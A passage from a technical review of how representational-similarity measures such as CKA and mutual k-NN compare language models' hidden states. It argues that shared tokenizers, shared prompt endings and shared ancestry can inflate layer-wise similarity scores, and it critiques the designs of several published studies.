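In the numerator, $s$ comes from token identity and $\rho\,\sigma^2$ comes from embedding geometry. The table below assumes $\sigma = 0.03$ and uses $\rho$ values of 0, 0.41 and 0.94. The nonzero values are two of the Llama 3 correlations from Lee and colleagues, 0.41 for a pair of untied input embeddings and 0.94 for a pair of tied matrices.

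| Chance of a shared ending | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.41$ | $\rho = 0.94$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The similarity score depends entirely on the embeddings when every prompt has a different ending, but hardly at all when one in a hundred pairs of prompts shares an ending.

For independent random vectors of width $d$, $\sigma^2$ is $1/d$ and $\rho$ is zero, so token identity dominates the score once $s$ is well above $1/d$. At a width of 4,096, $s = 0.001$ gives a score of 0.80. Wider models have less noise between tokens, so they come closer to the pure token-identity kernel. Ordinary CKA effectively adds $1/n$ to $s$, because every prompt shares its ending with itself. If no two prompts share an ending and the embeddings are unrelated, the score is $d/(d+n)$, which is almost exactly the approximation for random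 tables that Murphy and colleagues cite.

### How prompts end

If the prompts end in a hundred different tokens, all equally common, then $s = 0.01$. In natural text, some final tokens are much more common than others, and these contribute disproportionately to $s$ because the formula squares each token's share. If 30% of the prompts end in a full stop, that token alone contributes 0.09.

The effect does not keep growing as more prompts end in the same token. If they all do, as when a researcher puts each question into a template that closes with "Answer:", every row of $X$ is the same at layer 0. Centring then turns every entry into zero, and CKA becomes zero divided by zero, which some software reports as 0.

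*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared fourteen models on 800 reasoning problems, using ordinary CKA at the last token. It reports a score of 0.000 at the embedding layer, attributes this to distinct vocabularies, and concludes that later convergence does not come from tokenizer overlap. But the models include four from the Qwen 2.5 family, which share a tokenizer. Even for pairs with different tokenizers, ordinary CKA on 800 prompts should be well above zero, since unrelated noise produces a positive score. Prompts that all end with the same token would explain the exact zero better. The paper doesn't state how its prompts end, so this is a guess, but the result is weak evidence against a tokenizer effect.

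### Averaging over tokens

Researchers who average a text's hidden states avoid the dependence on one final token, but they get a different kernel with the same problem. If token $t$ occurs $c_{it}$ times in text $i$, which has $m_i$ tokens in all, then with orthonormal embeddings

$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{m_i m_j}\sum_t c_{it}\,c_{jt}$$

The sum counts matching pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens and "the dog slept" has three. If we ignore capital letters, "the" gives two matching pairs and "dog" gives one, so the entry for these sentences is $3/(5 \times 3) = 0.2$. This number is the same for every model with that tokenizer.

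Common tokens dominate these counts. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens and "river" 0.01%, "the" contributes 250,000 times as much to the expected overlap of two random texts. Centring removes the average overlap, but the remaining variation still comes largely from punctuation and function words. Repeated content words matter more in longer texts on distinct topics. Shared tokens then reflect the texts' topics, which makes it harder to separate the tokenizer's contribution from shared meaning.

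Text length has a separate effect, which *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) examines. Averaging many token vectors cancels out much of what distinguishes one text from another. For texts whose tokens are drawn at random from one distribution with $s = 0.01$, the formula above implies that the cosine between two averaged vectors rises from about 0.09 at ten tokens to 0.91 at a thousand, even though the longer texts are no closer in meaning.

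CKA subtracts the shared average, so length would not affect the score if all the texts were equally long. In a mixed sample, short texts lie much further from the average than long ones. The squared distance is proportional to $1/m$ for a text of $m$ tokens, so it is a hundred times larger for a ten-token text than for a thousand-token text. The short texts therefore dominate the kernel matrix in both models.

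### Tokens with long vectors

So far every token vector has had length 1. In general, the entry for two prompts that both end in token $t$ is the squared length of that token's vector. CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two models, so if a token's vector is three times as long as the others in both models, each pair of prompts ending in it counts $3^4 = 81$ times as much as a pair ending in another token.

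Training produces uneven vector lengths, especially in tied models. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against token frequency in OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the untied input embedding, the lengths clustered between about 0.8 and 1.0. In the tied matrix and the untied unembedding, they rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then fell for the most common tokens. The token-identity kernel of a tied model therefore gives extra weight to tokens of medium to high frequency. If two tied models have the same relationship between length and frequency, they share this weighting too.

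Deeper in the network, one token's hidden state can be so large that it determines the average over all tokens. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging this way in causal models, which read text from left to right, gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, including random pairs. The dominant token was near the start of the text, and the researchers had to leave out the first position to get usable scores.

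Centring in CKA corrects for this when all the texts have the same length, but it can fail when lengths differ. If the dominant vector $b$ is the same in every text, as it would be if the tokenizer puts a special marker at the start, the average for text $i$ is approximately $b/m_i$. After centring, the texts then differ mainly in $1/m_i$, so the kernel matrix mainly reflects text length. Two models with the same tokenizer have the same number of tokens in every text, so they again score close to 1.

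### How the pattern gets past layer 0

Each layer adds its update to what is already there. If $c_i$ is the sum of all the updates to prompt $i$'s last position so far, and $e_i$ is the embedding of its last token, the kernel matrix at that layer is

$$K_{ij} = e_i\cdot e_j + e_i\cdot c_j + c_i\cdot e_j + c_i\cdot c_j$$

The first term is the layer-0 kernel, unchanged. Its effect depends on the size of the updates. Two prompts with the same ending still have a cosine of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$ if the updates add up to a vector that is twice as long as the embedding, orthogonal to it, and unrelated from prompt to prompt. That cosine is small, but well above the noise between random vectors of width 4,096.

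The updates are also somewhat related. The feed-forward network at each position takes that position's hidden state as input, so in early layers it tends to add similar updates for the same token. Attention also brings in information from earlier tokens, so the last hidden state begins to depend on all the tokens the prompts have in common. After a few layers, the kernel is therefore a blend of the final-token kernel and the token-count kernel.

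None of this requires training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a study of how to tell whether one model derives from another, replaced all the parameters of seven models with random ones. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the last-token hidden states of these random models still had an average debiased CKA of 0.46. The paper attributes this to the shared transformer architecture, but the random models also received the same questions, so the figure includes any similarity from shared tokens. Usama and Chang found that untrained models also agreed on 59% of their five nearest neighbours, compared with less than 1% by chance. Their models came from eight families with various tokenizers, so a common tokenizer can't be the whole explanation, though texts with many words in common share tokens under most tokenizers.

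In trained models, the influence of the input token weakens with depth but persists through many layers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared activations for one word used in different senses with activations for synonyms. In nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, shared word form produced more overlap than shared meaning did. The paper's index of this lexical effect fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2, and in every model it stayed reliably above zero at all layers. The paper also compared the effect with a baseline computed from token embeddings and concluded that the models do not merely inherit it from layer 0.

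*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked up which token's embedding was closest to each hidden state. From about the eighth layer on, the closest token no longer reliably indicated the input token. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that in BERT, a model that reads in both directions, even simple baselines could usually match a token's hidden state to its state one layer earlier. A hidden state can therefore change little at each layer and still become hard to match to its input token after many layers.

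### Neighbours who share a word

Mutual k-NN ignores the size of the kernel entries, but token identity can still determine who the neighbours are. Suppose that $g$ other prompts share a given prompt's final token and lie closer to it than all the rest. If $g$ is smaller than $k$, all $g$ of them are among the $k$ nearest neighbours in both models. If $g$ is larger, both models choose their $k$ neighbours from the same group of $g$, and two random choices overlap by $k/g$ on average. For 2,000 prompts and $k = 10$, two models that agree on nothing else would score as follows:

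| Other prompts with the same ending | Expected mutual k-NN |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

Mutual k-NN is most inflated when the number of prompts sharing an ending is about $k$. A full stop that ends half the prompts can strongly affect CKA but barely change mutual k-NN. Rarer endings change it more. Wolfram and Schein, for example, noticed an invitation to follow somebody on Twitter among their matching neighbours. At layer 0, prompts with the same ending are at a distance of exactly zero from one another. If the software breaks these ties by row order, it will choose the same neighbours in both models and report perfect agreement.

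Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured how strongly prompts cluster by their final word. They took passages from Wikipedia, cut each off at a noun in its fourth sentence, and built sets of 10,000 passages in which every noun occurred equally often. They ran the passages through Qwen3-8B and checked what share of each passage's nearest neighbours ended in the same noun. For each passage, they checked as many neighbours as there were other passages with that noun, so a perfect cluster would score 1.

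The score stayed close to 1 in the early and middle layers, even though the preceding sentences were unrelated. In the final layers it fell to 0.2–0.4 for the sets with the most varied nouns, which is still hundreds of times the level expected without clustering.

Osman and colleagues studied intrinsic dimension and did not compare neighbours across models, but the clustering they found can raise mutual k-NN scores. In the set with 1,000 nouns and ten passages for each, a passage has only nine others with the same noun. If those nine are its nearest neighbours in two models, the models get a perfect mutual k-NN score for that passage at $k = 9$, even if their representations differ in other ways. Seven other models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, showed the change in intrinsic dimension that this kind of clustering predicts, so Qwen3 is probably not unusual. The effect should be weaker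 in natural samples, which contain fewer repeats per noun.

### Why the pattern can return near the output

In the last layers the model has to predict the next token, and the identity of the current one matters less. With $u_v$ as the unembedding vector of token $v$, $p_t(v)$ as its predicted probability and $y_t$ as the token that really comes next, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden state is

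$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_t} = \sum_v p_t(v)\,u_v - u_{y_t}$$

Training pushes the hidden state towards the vector of the correct next token and away from the vectors of the tokens the model expected, so prompts with the same next token end up with similar hidden states. The resulting kernel resembles the token-identity kernel, except that it depends on the next token instead of the prompt's last token.

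*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) used RSA to test whether models' hidden states are more similar for contexts with the same next token. It compared the hidden states with two similarity matrices. One had a 1 for every two contexts with the same next token and a 0 for all other pairs, and the other was based on the semantic classes of the language. Semantic organisation was strongest early in training, while organisation by next token alone grew stronger later.

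In a model with tied embeddings, $u_v$ is also the input embedding of token $v$, so the dot products in $EE^\top$ that shape the kernel at layer 0 also help shape it near the output. If two tied models have similar embeddings, that similarity can raise their score at both ends of the network. Untied models can also become more alike near the output, but through a separate unembedding matrix. In Llama 3's 8B and 70B models, the unembedding matrices are more similar to each other than the input embedding matrices are.

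Masked language models such as BERT learn to fill in missing tokens rather than predict the next one, so the token identity that returns in their later layers is that of the token at the same position. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) tracked the words "is", "are", "was" and "were" through three kinds of model. Their hidden states mixed together in the translation model and the ordinary language model. In the masked model, the masked words started as a separate cluster, then moved apart in later layers as the model predicted which word was missing.

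A match near the output is less clearly a confounder than one at layer 0, because two models have to compute something to agree on the next token, whereas they receive the last token of the prompt as input. The tokenizer still affects the match near the output, since it determines which continuations count as the same token. In models with tied embeddings, the output vectors for those tokens are also the input embeddings. Tying matters most for comparisons of small models. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, while those with 8 billion or more do not. OLMo 2 and 3 have untied embeddings at every size.

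## Are early layers more alike than later ones?

Published measurements disagree. Some show similarity falling with depth, others show it peaking in the middle or late layers, and one large comparison found it roughly level throughout. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers' choices of texts and measures. The broad comparisons also pool pairs of models that share a tokenizer with pairs that don't, so they can't show how much of the similarity between early layers comes from shared tokens.

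### One pair with a shared tokenizer, four without

A small experiment from 2026 does separate such pairs. Its author, a self-described newcomer to interpretability research who worked alone, ran 10,000 texts from the Pile through six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The author recorded hidden states at nine evenly spaced depths in each model and computed debiased CKA for all 81 layer combinations in each of five model pairs.

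| Pair | Tokenizer | Highest debiased CKA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Shared | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Different | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | Different | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | Different | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Pythia 2.8B | Different | 0.181 | 0.052 |

The two Llama models were most alike at the first layer measured (0.914) and almost as alike at the last (0.886). Scores for the other pairs peaked at about 0.2 in late layers, then dropped sharply in the last few. The means are well below the peaks partly because they include comparisons between layers at very different depths.

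The author attributes the Llama scores to the shared tokenizer and to similar embeddings at the start and unembeddings at the end. This is plausible because both models have tied embeddings and Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the two models' embedding matrices, so the same geometry could raise the score at both ends. But the author didn't test the explanation, and couldn't have with this design, because the only pair with a shared tokenizer is also the only pair from one family, and Meta pruned both models from the same larger one. It is also unclear whether the 0.914 describes the input embedding. The 1B model has 16 layers and the author numbers the last one 15, so "layer 0" may be the output of the first layer.

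The author also ran a permutation test on the cross-family pairs, shuffling the texts 500 times and recomputing the scores. No shuffle matched the real scores (p < 0.002), so chance doesn't explain the similarity. But shuffling breaks every link between the two models' inputs, including the words they have in common, so the test can't show whether the similarity comes from shared words or from similar computation.

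The author also doesn't report how the texts were cut, or whether the vectors come from the last token or an average over tokens. Documents in the Pile are often long, and researchers commonly cut them at a fixed number of tokens. The excerpts for two Llama models then end at the same character, but those for Llama and Pythia end at different ones, because their tokenizers split the same passage into different numbers of tokens. If the author did this and used the last token, the cross-family scores compare hidden states at different words. Early layers would then have almost nothing in common, and only later layers, which take in more of the preceding text, could agree. That would produce low scores and a late peak even if the models were quite similar. Averaging would mostly avoid the problem, since the two excerpts would overlap for nearly their whole length.

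Brown and colleagues had already compared EleutherAI's Pythia models, which share a tokenizer and training data, using a debiased form of CKA. The 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B models all strongly resembled the 6.9B model in their first layers. Brown and colleagues suggest that this is because early layers all perform "detokenization", which means turning awkward tokens into more useful units such as the compound "birthday party". Because the models share tokens, we would expect the same early match even if the layers did no detokenization.

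The match did not always last into the middle layers, where the 2.8B model had low CKA with every other Pythia model of a billion parameters or more. Brown and colleagues note that its architecture departs from the family's usual scaling pattern, so a shared tokenizer and data evidently don't guarantee similar middle layers.

### Early agreement follows the words

The idea that early layers are more alike predates the current generation of models. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared versions of ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. Under CKA, lower layers were more similar across architectures than higher ones. They attributed this to the lower layers being closer to the input, "which is always the same words".

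Their method makes that explanation especially likely. Each row of their tables represented a single word in a sentence, and if a tokenizer had split the word, they kept the hidden state of its last piece. Every occurrence of "the" therefore started from nearly the same vector within a given model, whichever tokenizer the model used. (ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, but it also gives each word the same starting vector every time.) Suppose that "the" and the comma each make up 5% of the words. The chance that two randomly chosen rows both hold "the" or both hold the comma is then 0.005. If cosines between different words have a standard deviation of 0.03, the rough formula in the previous section shows that these matches are enough to give a debiased CKA of about 0.85 between models with entirely unrelated embeddings.

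Wu and colleagues also compared models with random parameters. Random models from the same family, either GPT-2 or XLNet, were more alike than random models from different families. Training data can't explain this, since the models were untrained. Wu and colleagues attribute it to intrinsic aspects of a family, and a shared tokenizer could be one of these. The bottom layers of trained models also resembled many layers of the random ones, perhaps because a random model passes its input upwards largely unchanged.

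In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) directly tested whether agreement between models' early layers depends on words or on meaning. They compared 16 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, averaging each sentence's hidden states over its tokens. For each of 750 sentences, they produced a paraphrase and a scrambled version. They then used RSA to compare one model's distances between the original sentences with another model's distances between the originals and the altered versions.

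In the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned nearly as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases. Near the output, paraphrases aligned better than scrambled sentences, with RSA scores of 0.44 and 0.22, compared with 0.47 for intact sentences. The first-layer result makes sense given the averaging, because the average of a sentence's token vectors at layer 0 doesn't depend on their order. A scrambled sentence has almost the same average as the original, differing only where the scrambling removed punctuation or changed how a word splits into tokens. A paraphrase's average differs more because it uses different words.

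The same contrast appears inside a single model. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares a sentence with its paraphrase at each layer and reports low similarity in early layers and high similarity in the central ones.

Wu and Khosla found that the early layers of different models can represent text similarly even when it contains no real words. Their human-written test items included lists of nonwords, which have neither meaning nor sentence structure. In the earliest layers, representations matched across models at least as well for these lists as for proper sentences. After those layers, the match was closer for sentences than for nonword lists, and the match for sentences peaked in the middle of the network.

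### Similarity that stays level with depth

Wolfram and Schein got a different result with their 24 models. For each layer of one model, they found the most similar layer of another, and the mutual k-NN score of this best match hardly varied between early, middle and late layers. The scores were far above the chance level of about 0.005.

A layer's best match in another model usually lay at about the same relative depth, such as 30% of the way through each. For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths agreed more than other combinations. Adjacent layers are too similar to count as independent evidence, so Wolfram and Schein checked this by reshuffling blocks of neighbouring layers. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.005. The correspondence is looser between models of very different sizes. The early layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B matched those of the 32-layer Mistral-7B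 almost one to one, but many of its middle layers matched only a few of Mistral's.

A shared tokenizer can't explain the whole pattern, since most of these pairs have different tokenizers. But Wolfram and Schein don't report results separately for pairs that share one. Nine of their models belong to the Llama 3 series and six to the first two generations of Gemma, so around a fifth of the 276 pairs share a tokenizer. If those pairs scored higher in early layers than the others, you couldn't tell from the published averages.

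Two further tests changed the models' input. In the first, Wolfram and Schein generated 2,048 random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. Early layers were similar across models, and so were late layers, but middle layers were not. The early layers of one model were also similar to the late layers of another, because both grouped the strings by their last few characters. For example, a string ending in "Uc" had other strings ending in "Uc" as neighbours.

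Grouping strings by their last character can by itself produce a high similarity score. If the strings end in each of the 94 printable characters equally often, each string shares its last character with about 22 others. If each model's ten nearest neighbours are a random selection from those 22, two models will share 46% of them on average, even if their representations have nothing else in common. This is the last-token effect from the previous section, and it occurs across different tokenizers because the strings end in the same characters for every model.

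The second test removed most of the shared words instead. One model processed passages from books in English, and the other processed the same passages in German translation. The match became much weaker, but layers at corresponding depths still matched better than other pairs of layers, and the match was strongest in the middle layers. Names, numbers and some punctuation survive translation, but this small overlap can't easily explain a peak in the middle, because surface text influences early layers most strongly. Of the results so far, this is the best evidence that the two models' middle layers share something beyond the words.

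### Similarity that peaks in the middle

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models, which share a tokenizer, and still found the best match in the middle layers. They compared features from sparse autoencoders rather than comparing hidden states directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. The researchers paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most closely, then compared the geometry of the paired features.

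The main measure was singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which keeps the main directions of each space and finds the combinations of them that correlate best. It peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one, both about halfway through. Early layers scored around 0.35, and the 9B model's layer 39, near its output, averaged 0.37. Randomly paired features scored below 0.04. RSA gave much lower scores but the same pattern, with a peak of 0.22 and scores below 0.08 in the earliest and latest layers.

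The correlations used to pair the features, by contrast, were highest between the two models' early layers and again near the output. If a feature in each model fires on the word "river", their activity will correlate strongly, because both models receive it at the same positions. SVCCA scores are high only if the features' vectors are also arranged alike. Early layers can therefore respond to the same tokens without sharing much geometry, which probably explains the difference, although Son and colleagues didn't test this.

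*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which studies small models, reports a still sharper contrast between early and later layers. It derives one axis for each of 33 categories of material, then tests whether different models arrange the axes alike. At an early layer, agreement across 55 pairs of models averaged just 0.027. Peak agreement was 0.554 higher on average. At layer 0, all 33 axes were the same vector, so there was no arrangement to compare.

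Identical axes at layer 0 would be unsurprising if the prompts in every category ended with the same tokens. That design would remove the effect of token identity, so any later agreement must come from the layers. The result would then be a useful counterexample to the claim that early layers are always most alike, but it would apply only to this specific setup, not to hidden states in general.

### Why the results disagree

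| Comparison | Measure | Tokenizers | Where similarity is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's experiment, Llama pair | Debiased CKA | Shared | First layer, then last |
| Newcomer's experiment, other pairs | Debiased CKA | Different | Late layers |
| Brown and colleagues, Pythia | Debiased CKA | Shared | Early layers |
| Wu and colleagues | CKA, word by word | Mixed | Early layers |
| Wu and Khosla, varied sentences | RSA | Mixed | Early layers |
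| Wu and Khosla, same sentences | Procrustes, linear prediction | Mixed | Middle layers |
| Wolfram and Schein, web text | Mutual k-NN | Mixed | About level |
| Wolfram and Schein, random strings | Mutual k-NN | Mixed | Early and late layers |
| Wolfram and Schein, English and German | Mutual k-NN | Mixed | Middle layers |
| Son and colleagues | SVCCA on paired features | Shared | Middle layers |

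The two rows for Wu and Khosla's sentences show that changing only the measure can reverse the trend. With the same models and texts, RSA declined with depth, while Procrustes alignment and linear prediction (which fits any linear map from one model to the other) rose through the middle layers. Wu and Khosla don't explain the difference. A few directions with very high variance may dominate the fitted maps, whereas their version of RSA ranks the distances and gives every pair of sentences the same weight. If the models share those directions in the middle layers, the maps will fit well there even if many individual distances differ.

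If many of Wolfram and Schein's texts end in a full stop, that shared ending could dominate CKA at layer 0 but would hardly affect mutual k-NN. The flat profile they found is therefore compatible with a strong tokenizer effect under CKA. They also did not measure layer 0, where the effect is purest. They took their first measurement after layer 1, when attention had already mixed in earlier tokens.

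Another problem with ordinary CKA is that the size of its upward bias can change with depth. Usama and Chang divided each of their models at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer a problem correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

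The drop is large and consistent, exceeding 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. But with only 800 prompts, the bias in ordinary CKA can be large, and it shrinks when hidden states vary along fewer directions. If hidden states vary along many directions in early layers and only a few near the output, ordinary CKA would fall even if real agreement did not change. Usama and Chang's own baseline is a reason for caution, because pairs of random models averaged 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models. They take this to mean that much of the similarity is architectural, but bias and shared input words could also contribute.

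A more informative experiment would run the same texts through many models, apply several similarity measures from layer 0 onwards, and report results separately for pairs with and without a common tokenizer. The newcomer's experiment comes closest to this, but a single Llama pair is weak evidence.

### Similar inputs, different middle layers

Even a perfect match at the input is weak evidence of what happens in later layers. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. The study used 40 models of 310 million parameters, each trained on up to about 100 million tokens. All the models shared Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the same architecture and the same training recipe. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian.

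The researchers first used Procrustes alignment to match each pair of models on 3,000 common English words. They then tested 1,000 other English concepts on 50 contrasts, such as red against white. For a contrast with direction $\hat u$, the disagreement between models A and B is

$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w\in C}\Big|\langle x_w^A,\hat u^A\rangle - \langle x_w^B,\hat u^B\rangle\Big|$$

where $C$ is the set of test concepts and $x_w^A$ is model A's vector for concept $w$. If "wedding dress" lies further towards white in one model than in the other, the difference adds to $D$. Finally, they subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random seed. What remains is the excess associated with the second language.

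The excess, which is the extra disagreement that a second language brings, averaged 0.014 in the input embeddings and 0.386 in the hidden states that take context into account. It was small at the input, peaked in the middle layers, and fell again towards the output. This peak is compatible with studies that find middle layers most alike, because those studies measure how similar two models are overall.

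But the gap between 0.014 and 0.386 exaggerates the contrast, because the hidden states produce much larger projections than the embeddings do, which makes every disagreement larger too. The disagreement between English-only models with different seeds was already 0.11 to 0.15 in the embeddings and 2.3 to 3.2 in the hidden states. Relative to those baselines, the excess is only modestly larger in the hidden states (about 14%) than in the embeddings (about 11%).

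Other measures give mixed results. The excess in pairwise cosines, which don't depend on vector length, was 0.014 in embeddings and 0.042 in hidden states. But the excess in disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours was larger in embeddings, at 0.029, than in hidden states, at 0.015. The middle-layer peak has better support, since it remained when Mukherjee and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length. Each bilingual condition had only one training run, so the figures for individual languages are less certain than the overall pattern.

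The neighbour results also seem to partly reflect shared tokens. The ten concepts on which models agreed most about neighbours were all two-word phrases, such as "extended mother", "extended father" and "sacred prayer". The ten on which they agreed least were all single words, such as "vegan" and "bamboo", with disagreement of at least 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrases that begin with the same word probably end up as neighbours in any model, regardless of what it has learned about their meaning. Some of the agreement in this controlled experiment may therefore come from the wording of the test concepts.

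Later layers can diverge even when models start from identical parameters. Brown and colleagues examined copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. On a harder test, some used grammar, while others relied on the shortcut that sentences with the same words must agree. They stitched pairs of copies together without a connecting layer. Joining the copies early in the network barely reduced accuracy. When they were joined more than three quarters of the way through, accuracy fell significantly if one copy used grammar and the other used the shortcut, but hardly at all if both used the same strategy.

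Whether later layers look less alike than early ones can depend on the text used. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, which has the same tokenizer. On web text, layers at the same depth matched closely throughout the two models. On prompts designed to test whether a model follows instructions, the later layers were much less alike.

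## Is the tokenizer the cause, or shared data and ancestry?

Models that share a tokenizer usually also share a developer, who trains them on similar text with a similar recipe and sometimes builds one from another's weights. The tokenizer or any of these other factors could make their hidden states alike, so a high similarity score within a model family doesn't show which one did.

Testing more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose each shared factor adds a fixed amount to a pair's similarity score:

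$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_D D + \beta_W W$$

$T$, $D$ and $W$ are 1 if the two models share a tokenizer, training data or inherited weights, respectively, and 0 otherwise. If every pair in a study shares either all three or none, the scores determine only the sum $\beta_T+\beta_D+\beta_W$, however many texts the researcher uses. Separating the factors requires pairs that share some of them but not others.

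### How Meta built the small Llama models

The Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models, which scored 0.914 at the first layer measured, share a tokenizer, training data and ancestry. According to Meta's announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made both by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of the network). Meta then trained them to reproduce the predictions of Llama 3.1's 8B and 70B models (distillation). Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives the same account.

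The released weights support this. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) used a statistical test to match layers of the two small models with the layers of the 8B model they probably came from. The units kept in the 3B model's first feed-forward network seemed to be spread evenly across those of the 8B model.

So the small models may have inherited part of their match at layer 0. Pruning can produce a match even if the parent's token vectors are pure noise. The 8B model's vectors hold 4,096 numbers, the 3B model's 3,072 and the 1B model's 2,048. If Meta had picked the coordinates to keep at random, separately for each model, the two small models would have 1,536 of them in common on average. Their tables of dot products between tokens would then correlate at about

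$$r \approx \frac{1536}{\sqrt{2048 \times 3072}} \approx 0.61$$

If all of the 1B model's coordinates were also in the 3B model, the figure would be 0.82. Lee and colleagues measured 0.94 in the finished models. Inheritance could therefore explain much of the match, but Meta doesn't describe how it pruned the embeddings, and up to 9 trillion tokens of later training may have overwritten the inherited geometry. Any that survived probably came from the 8B model's unembedding, because the 1B model's matrix resembles that far more than it resembles the 8B input embedding.

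Distillation is another possible source. In ordinary training, the model learns from the one token that really comes next. In distillation it learns from the probability $q_t(v)$ that the teacher gives to every token $v$, and the gradient for the unembedding vector of $v$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_v} = \sum_t \big(p_t(v) - q_t(v)\big)\,h_t$$

Both small models learned from the same teachers, so their unembeddings, which are also their input embeddings, had similar targets. This direct form of distillation requires teacher and student to use the same vocabulary, which makes it even harder to separate the tokenizer's effect from that of the shared training signal.

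Even so, a common developer and tokenizer don't guarantee a match, as Gemma 2's 27B model shows.

### Same data, different tokenizer

Two studies from 2026 try to separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effects of shared data and ancestry. Both compare models' predicted tokens rather than their hidden states, so they provide only indirect evidence about early layers.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave models 250 prompts such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is" and listed each model's 20 highest-scoring next tokens as text strings. For each prompt, they divided the number of strings on both models' lists by the number on at least one, then averaged over prompts. To correct for strings that are likely to appear whatever the prompt, they also measured the overlap between lists from mismatched prompts and subtracted it to get the excess similarity.

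Most of their analysis uses hidden states from near the end of the network, converted into token lists with the unembedding. The comparison that matters most here uses the models' final outputs instead, and focuses on Pythia and other models trained on the same corpus, the Pile.

| Pairs | Main difference | Number of pairs | Excess similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models of different sizes | Size | 3 | 0.43 |
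| Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B | Project | 3 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and RWKV-4-Pile | Architecture | 6 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and Cerebras-GPT | Tokenizer, developer and recipe | 12 | 0.35 |
| No documented relationship | Data and most other things | 6 | 0.15 |

The paper contradicts itself about RWKV, a recurrent model. It says in one sentence that RWKV and Pythia have different tokenizers, but its table lists only architecture as the main difference, and its discussion treats 0.43 as the same-tokenizer score. The table is almost certainly right, since the RWKV-4 models trained on the Pile used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, as Pythia does. The RWKV result therefore shows that similarity can persist when the architecture changes, and only the Cerebras-GPT comparison tests a change of tokenizer.

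Pairs of models trained on the Pile score 0.28 above unrelated pairs when they share a tokenizer and 0.20 above when they don't, so about 70% of the difference remains. This is good evidence that shared data can make predictions alike without a shared tokenizer. It is weaker evidence of how much the tokenizer adds, because Cerebras-GPT also has a different developer and recipe. String matching also counts some agreements as disagreements when tokenizers differ. For example, two models may be about to write the same city name but begin it with fragments of different lengths.

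The tokenizers were also fairly similar. Cerebras-GPT uses the same vocabulary as GPT-Neo, and Lopardo and colleagues could match about three quarters of GPT-Neo's tokens with Pythia's. A tokenizer with less overlap might lower the score further.

Wu, Zhao and Chen also tested whether similarity could separate groups of models whose tokenizers hardly differ. They used 16 Qwen models with the same core vocabulary, divided into Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and a group that DeepSeek had trained further. Similarity separated the groups moderately well. A random pair from the same group scored higher than a random pair from different groups 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Something other than the tokenizer must account for this separation.

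They write that their sample has no pairs from one lineage with different tokenizers. It seems to have two, because Mistral and Microsoft both changed vocabularies between the models included. Near the final layer, excess similarity is 0.28 for Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B and 0.23 for Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4, compared with 0.17 for unrelated pairs. Two pairs can't establish much, but a study of this question needs pairs of this kind.

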